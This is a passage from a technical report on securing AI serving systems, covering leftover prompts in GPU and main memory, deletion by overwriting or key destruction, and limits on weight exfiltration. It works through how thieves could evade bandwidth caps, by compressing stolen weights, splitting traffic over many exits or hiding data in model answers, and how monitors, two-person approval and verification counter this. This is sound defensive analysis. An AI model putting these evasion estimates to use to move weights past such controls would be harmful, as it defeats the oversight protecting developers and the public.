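NVIDIA promises less for ordinary mode. According to its CUDA reference, the basic allocation function doesn't clear the memory it returns. The driver may still clear memory that passes from one process to another, but an operator who relies on this should test the installed driver. It is safer to give each GPU to one tenant at a time, and to overwrite its memory or restart the GPU before the next tenant uses it.

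A driver that clears memory between processes can't isolate users who share an engine, because the engine keeps its memory and reuses KV pages across requests. If a bug makes the engine read a page before writing to it, the next user may get results based on the previous user's text.

#### Prompts left in main memory

Running a model on a GPU also doesn't keep prompts out of the server's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5-9B with part of the model on the GPU. The researchers put unique markers in their prompts and searched a copy of main memory after each stage. They found nine markers immediately after a request and, after two more requests to the same process, all 16 used by then.

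Having the software clear its memory greatly reduced the number of prompts left behind, with little slowdown, but didn't remove them all. The tests used consumer software, so a large serving system may leave more or fewer. Linux clears memory before giving it to another process, which prevents ordinary processes from reading the leftover prompts, but someone who takes a snapshot of the running process still gets them.

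### Overwriting, deallocation and key destruction

The usual American reference on deletion is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The current revision became final on 26 September 2025 and replaced the 2014 version. The public draft of July 2025 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines three levels of sanitization. Clearing protects against simple recovery through the device's normal interface. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but can leave the device usable. Destroying also makes such recovery infeasible, and it makes the device unusable.

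| Method | What happens to the data | What can survive | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deallocation | The system marks the space as free | Everything, until new data replace it | Almost none |
| Overwriting | New values replace the old ones | Parts of the drive the program can't address | About 500 seconds at 2 GB per second |
| Key destruction | The encrypted data stay but become unreadable | Unencrypted copies, or everything if a copy of the key remains | Under a second |

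Overwriting counts as clearing when a program does it through ordinary writes. It works poorly on flash drives, which spread writes over spare cells to reduce wear. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard, users can address only 900 GB of a drive's 1,024 GB physical capacity, but old data can be anywhere in the 1,024 GB. They advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, which adds very little protection, and recommend purging or destroying it instead.

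For cloud storage, destroying the key may be the only way to purge data, because the customer can't reach the physical drives. The draft sets conditions for relying on it:

- The data must have been encrypted before they were first stored. Encrypting a disk that already contains plaintext can leave the old plaintext behind.
- Every copy of the key has to go, including backups and copies held by others. Destroying the master key is enough only if the data key exists nowhere in unwrapped form.
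- The organisation has to know where its keys are, which is harder when software manages them than when the drive does.

NIST says the final revision gives clearer guidance on keys managed outside the storage device, which is how keys for model weights are usually managed.

Encrypting each tenant's cache entries with a separate key also lets the operator delete one tenant's data from a shared disk by destroying that tenant's key, without affecting the others' data. Overwriting only part of a disk is less reliable because the drive may have moved old data elsewhere.

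Destroying a key does not change the encrypted file, so an operator cannot confirm the deletion by inspecting the file. The operator has to rely on records of where the key and the plaintext went.

### Counting the copies from one rollout

Suppose an operator deploys a 1 TB model to four machines with eight GPUs each. The model store has one encrypted file and a backup. Each machine downloads the encrypted file to its local disk, decrypts it in main memory and loads it onto its GPUs. The decrypted weights also stay in main memory because nothing has overwritten them. The operator saves an unencrypted snapshot of all the workers on one machine, and a nightly job backs up the snapshot volume. Later, the owner retires the model by destroying its master key.

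| Location | Copies | After destroying the master key | After also switching off the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model store | 1 | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Backup of the store | 1 | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Local disks | 4 | Unreadable | Unreadable |
| Main memory | 4 | Readable | Gone |
| GPU memory | 4 | Readable | Gone |
| Snapshot | 1 | Readable | Readable |
| Backup of the snapshot | 1 | Readable | Readable |
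| **Readable copies** | **16 at the start, given the key** | **10** | **2** |

Destroying the key disables only six of the 16 copies, and switching off the machines removes eight more. The snapshot and its backup remain, and they are the easiest to forget because the people who manage the model store may not have created them.

The result is worse if the snapshot was taken while the unwrapped data key was still in memory. Anyone with the snapshot could extract the key and decrypt the six encrypted copies as well, even though the master key no longer exists. The loader can prevent this by erasing the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, provided the snapshot is taken afterwards.

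If the operator had encrypted the snapshot with a separate data key, wrapped by the same master key, destroying the master key would have disabled eight copies instead of six. The other eight would have disappeared when the power went off.

The master key may have a backup, and some services delay its destruction in case a customer deletes it by mistake. AWS's key service waits between 7 and 30 days. During that time the key can't decrypt anything, but an administrator can still cancel the deletion. The owner should count the encrypted copies as recoverable until the waiting period ends.

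## Limiting what a legitimate holder can send out

Destroying a key makes the stored copies of a model unreadable, but a running inference worker still holds the weights unencrypted. An intruder who controls the worker, or an engineer with permission to log in to it, can read them without stealing a key or impersonating anyone. The operator can limit how many people and programs have this access and how much data they can send out.

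### Leaks by authorised recipients

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, a link to download the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta did not publicly identify the source, but it was most likely someone Meta had approved.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. People were able to run the leaked copy even though it was quantised.

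A bandwidth limit on the developers' own servers would have made no difference in either case, because both companies had deliberately sent out the weights and the recipients had complete files on machines they controlled. If the recipients had only been able to query the models over the internet, they would have had no weights to post.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented the theft of a frontier model's weights from a serving system. Alper's autumn Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, mentions only a few known cases of stolen weights of any kind. She reports that the US congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt. The intruders at Fireworks AI reached a few customers' unfinished weights, but the company doesn't say in its account that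 they took them from its inference service.

The lack of a documented theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company may not notice or disclose one. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic say that Chinese companies have copied their models in a different way, by training other models on their answers. This reproduces some of a model's abilities without its weights, and a bandwidth limit does little to prevent it because the copier needs only ordinary answers.

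### Fewer people, programs and copies

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access their task requires. An inference worker has to read the weights in GPU memory, but it doesn't need to open connections to the internet or list the other models in the store. An engineer investigating slow responses usually needs timings and logs, not the weights.

RAND's deployment guide recommends that operators let only authorised users store and transfer weights over the network, put the systems that process weights on separate network segments, isolate weight storage from outside access, and keep a central inventory of the models in production. Without the inventory, an operator could forget a copy and fail to restrict access to it.

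Every additional copy also adds people and programs that can read the weights. RAND's guide recommends regular backups and lists theft among the threats they mitigate. A backup helps an operator recover from loss or tampering, but it can't prevent theft and is itself another copy that could be stolen. One encrypted backup with a separately stored key is a reasonable compromise.

#### Two-person approval

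With two-person approval, nobody can get the weights on their own authority. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee requests access by logging in with a physical security key and giving a reason. A second person must authorise the request at that time, and the permission expires automatically.

Suppose 20 engineers can request access, and each account has a 1% chance of being under an intruder's control at some point in a year. If the accounts are independent, an intruder has about an 18% chance of getting at least one but only a 1.7% chance of getting at least two. Real accounts aren't independent, since one phishing campaign or login flaw could affect many of them. An intruder with one account might also persuade an honest colleague to approve the request, so that colleague has to be able to judge the stated reason and feel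 free to refuse.

Requiring approval to read the weights doesn't restrict the inference worker, which loads them automatically whenever it starts. Nobody could approve each read while the worker answers users. The operator can instead require a second person's approval for changes to the worker's code, firewall rules and bandwidth limit. Anthropic describes extra reviews and signed changes for code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure.

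### How long an export takes

Weights are much larger than the answers a model writes, so a limit on outgoing traffic can slow down a theft without affecting most users. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At 10 Mbit/s, the same export takes 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days. This assumes the thief needs the whole terabyte, has one exit, and can use that exit's full capacity. The table varies these assumptions for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

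| Assumption | Data to send | Usable rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, one exit | 1 TB | 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| Compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 10 Mbit/s | 32 hours |
| A quarter of the model | 250 GB | 10 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Four exits, each with its own limit | 1 TB | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| Users' answers take up 60% of the limit | 1 TB | 4 Mbit/s | 23 days |
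| Data hidden in answers, at a tenth of the limit | 1 TB | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |
| Compressed, four exits, a tenth of each limit | 144 GB | 4 Mbit/s | 3.3 days |

#### Compression

The figure of 1.15 bits comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief can compress a model further than ordinary quantisation does, because the compressed model doesn't have to run well immediately and can be repaired later with more training. The researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%.

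Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. For a model already stored at one byte per parameter, the reduction is only sevenfold.

The evidence for larger models is mixed. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits, although it got only a twentieth as much repair training. The researchers suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they based that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and didn't fully test the compressed model's abilities. An operator should plan for a thief who needs to send far less than the full file, though a hundredfold reduction in a working frontier model remains unproven.

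#### Partial theft

A quarter of a model's weights usually has much less than a quarter of the model's value, because the model can't work without the missing layers. This doesn't hold if the thief already has most of the weights. For example, if a company fine-tunes a public 1 TB model with an adapter 1% of its size, only the 10 GB adapter is secret, and sending it at 10 Mbit/s takes 2.2 hours. The limit therefore has to be based on the size of the secret part rather than the complete model.

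Frequent weight updates make slow theft harder. If the trainer installs a new version every few seconds, a thief who reads directly from live memory for days will collect pieces of many versions. Frequent updates don't help if the thief can save one complete version locally and send that.

#### Exits and legitimate traffic

Operators often limit outbound traffic per server, so an intruder can steal the weights of a larger service faster, even if each server's limit is strict. Suppose each server writes 10,000 tokens per second for all its users, and each token takes four bytes. The server needs only 0.32 Mbit/s for its answers, and sending out 1 TB at that rate takes 289 days. An intruder who controlled 100 such servers could send out the same amount in 2.9 days.

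Legitimate traffic has two opposite effects. It uses up some of the allowance, which slows the thief down, but it can also conceal stolen data. Brown and colleagues estimated how long an export would take if it had to be hidden inside the service's ordinary answers:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the time in days, M the model's size in bits, and c the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits that each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, at most 200,000 accounts, and a share of one tenth. The formula then gives:

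| What the average user receives | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

Export time depends more on the kind of output than on compression. Adding images cuts it about fiftyfold, and adding voice cuts it another twentyfold. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest also limiting transfers inside the serving system. If separate servers create the images and audio, the servers with the language model's weights only have to send them text, so the operator can strictly limit that link.

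### When a bandwidth limit buys time

A limit delays a theft long enough to matter only under certain conditions:

- All the data that leaves the machines has to pass through the limited exits. Logs, crash reports, backups and software maintenance are easy to leave out, and somebody who carries a disk out of the building bypasses the network altogether.
- A machine that the intruder doesn't control has to enforce the limit.
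- The useful secret has to be large compared with the amount of data that the limit lets through, which rules out decryption keys and prompts.
- Someone has to detect the theft and stop it before it is complete.

The operator has to limit traffic at the boundary around the whole group of machines, where mainly requests and answers need to cross. Workers inside the group exchange weights and caches at hundreds of gigabits per second, so a limit of 10 Mbit/s on each worker's network card would stop the service.

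Many estimates are weakest in their assumptions about detection. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives only a 17% chance over 188 days. A 1% chance per day would give 85%. They acknowledge that their model doesn't account for how more activity by the attacker might raise the chance of detection, so a constant rate probably understates the chance of detecting a thief who sends as fast as possible.

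The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work for several weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. Nobody took weights, and an API key wouldn't have provided them. But over three weeks, a 10 Mbit/s limit on outgoing data would let out about 2.3 TB.

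A cap on the total data sent out limits theft even if nobody detects it in time. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through the network, whatever method they used. But a service keeps answering users, so the operator has to keep raising the cap, and if it does so every day, the cap becomes a rate limit again.

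#### Stricter limits without cutting off users

A limit low enough to protect a compressed model could also block legitimate answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial remedy. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so the operator can compress answers before they reach the exit and set a lower limit. The paper also outlines a more drastic arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model outside the boundary, and the weaker model writes the full text for the user. This might suit an unusually dangerous model, but users would lose whatever the stronger model could contribute only by writing the answer itself.

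Checking the answers makes it harder to hide data in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines such checks with a bandwidth limit and a rule that each outgoing message must match an incoming request. The rule prevents a compromised server from starting an export without outside help. An attacker with customer accounts can still send requests, so the paper also recommends verifying customers' identities.

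Developers can also change the weights themselves, but Brown and colleagues got only modest results from this. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, delayed attackers who could work out the arrangement but didn't reliably stop them.

A watermark was more useful. The researchers hid 128 bits in the weights of one layer to record where and when a copy was in use, and recovered them without error after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. A watermark would help a developer with several customers find out whose copy leaked, though it can't prevent an export. According to Mensch, the leaked Mistral model had a watermark.

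### What developers say they do

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It explained that the large size of the weights gives the defender an advantage, because unusual traffic can reveal an export before it is complete. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make an undetected export very difficult. Its public accounts give no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long an export would take.

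The standard also leaves out the people best placed to export the weights. Anthropic's 2025 report covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes anyone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 is sufficient against them.

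Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its production service come from a specific set of weights. The company was also signing all its internal token traffic, which had already revealed one harmless fault. In May, it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had tested workloads in prototype isolated environments, though without the matching physical security, and planned to deploy inference systems in such environments "in the near future".

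In June 2024, OpenAI reported that several people must approve access to the weights stored in its research systems, and that the network allows outgoing connections only to listed destinations. Such a list blocks exports to unlisted servers but does not cap the amount of data, so an intruder who controlled a listed destination could still receive the whole model. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous capability instead of describing individual controls.

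#### What outsiders have checked

Most of these accounts come from the developers themselves. Anthropic says third parties audited its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. It also lists certifications such as ISO 27001, which involve audits of a company's security management. A reader can't tell from a certificate whether the bandwidth limit would stop a particular export.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an appendix on the security of model weights. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report, but its review concerns the section on risks from automated research and development. Since April 2026, Anthropic has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request external reviews of risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report, the trust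 had not requested a review of that report.

The compute provider is another gap. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the company that hosts them. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the post considers this protection unlikely to hold against such teams at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must apply equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against insiders. That is a reasonable answer if somebody verifies the controls, but a provider that controls the network could still remove a bandwidth limit, and confidential computing only partly keeps the weights from the provider.

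### RAND's security levels and the EU's Code

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state cyber units, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same units, in their highest-priority operations |

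SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 offer different protection despite their similar names, since ASL-3 doesn't cover threats from insiders who can reach the systems that process weights. RAND's study recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which programs use the weights.

RAND's newer deployment guide is a checklist rather than a scale. It includes encryption in transit and limits on who may transfer weights, both of which apply to transfers inside a serving system. It lists neither a bandwidth limit nor two-person approval, so an operator could follow the whole list and still let one compromised worker send out a model at full speed.

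The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about authorised holders. Its chapter on safety and security recommends that developers:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and into memory that doesn't persist;
- authorise only the people and software that need access, and review that access regularly;
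- harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting the rate of output.

The Code's rule on decryption would be a reason not to save an unencrypted snapshot of a running worker to disk. Its rule on interfaces supports bandwidth limits, although the Code doesn't specify a maximum bandwidth. A company that signs the Code may use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

| Document | Whom it binds |
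|---|---|
| RAND's levels and deployment guide | Nobody, unless a contract or a company's own policy adopts them |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody directly, though companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk on the EU market |
| A developer's own safety policy | The developer, which can usually revise it |

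Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the Code. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that its protection is adequate.

The duty falls on the model's provider. A company that only hosts another developer's model generally has no duty of its own under Article 55, even though its workers hold the weights. The developer therefore has to write limits on copies, access and outgoing traffic into the hosting contract.
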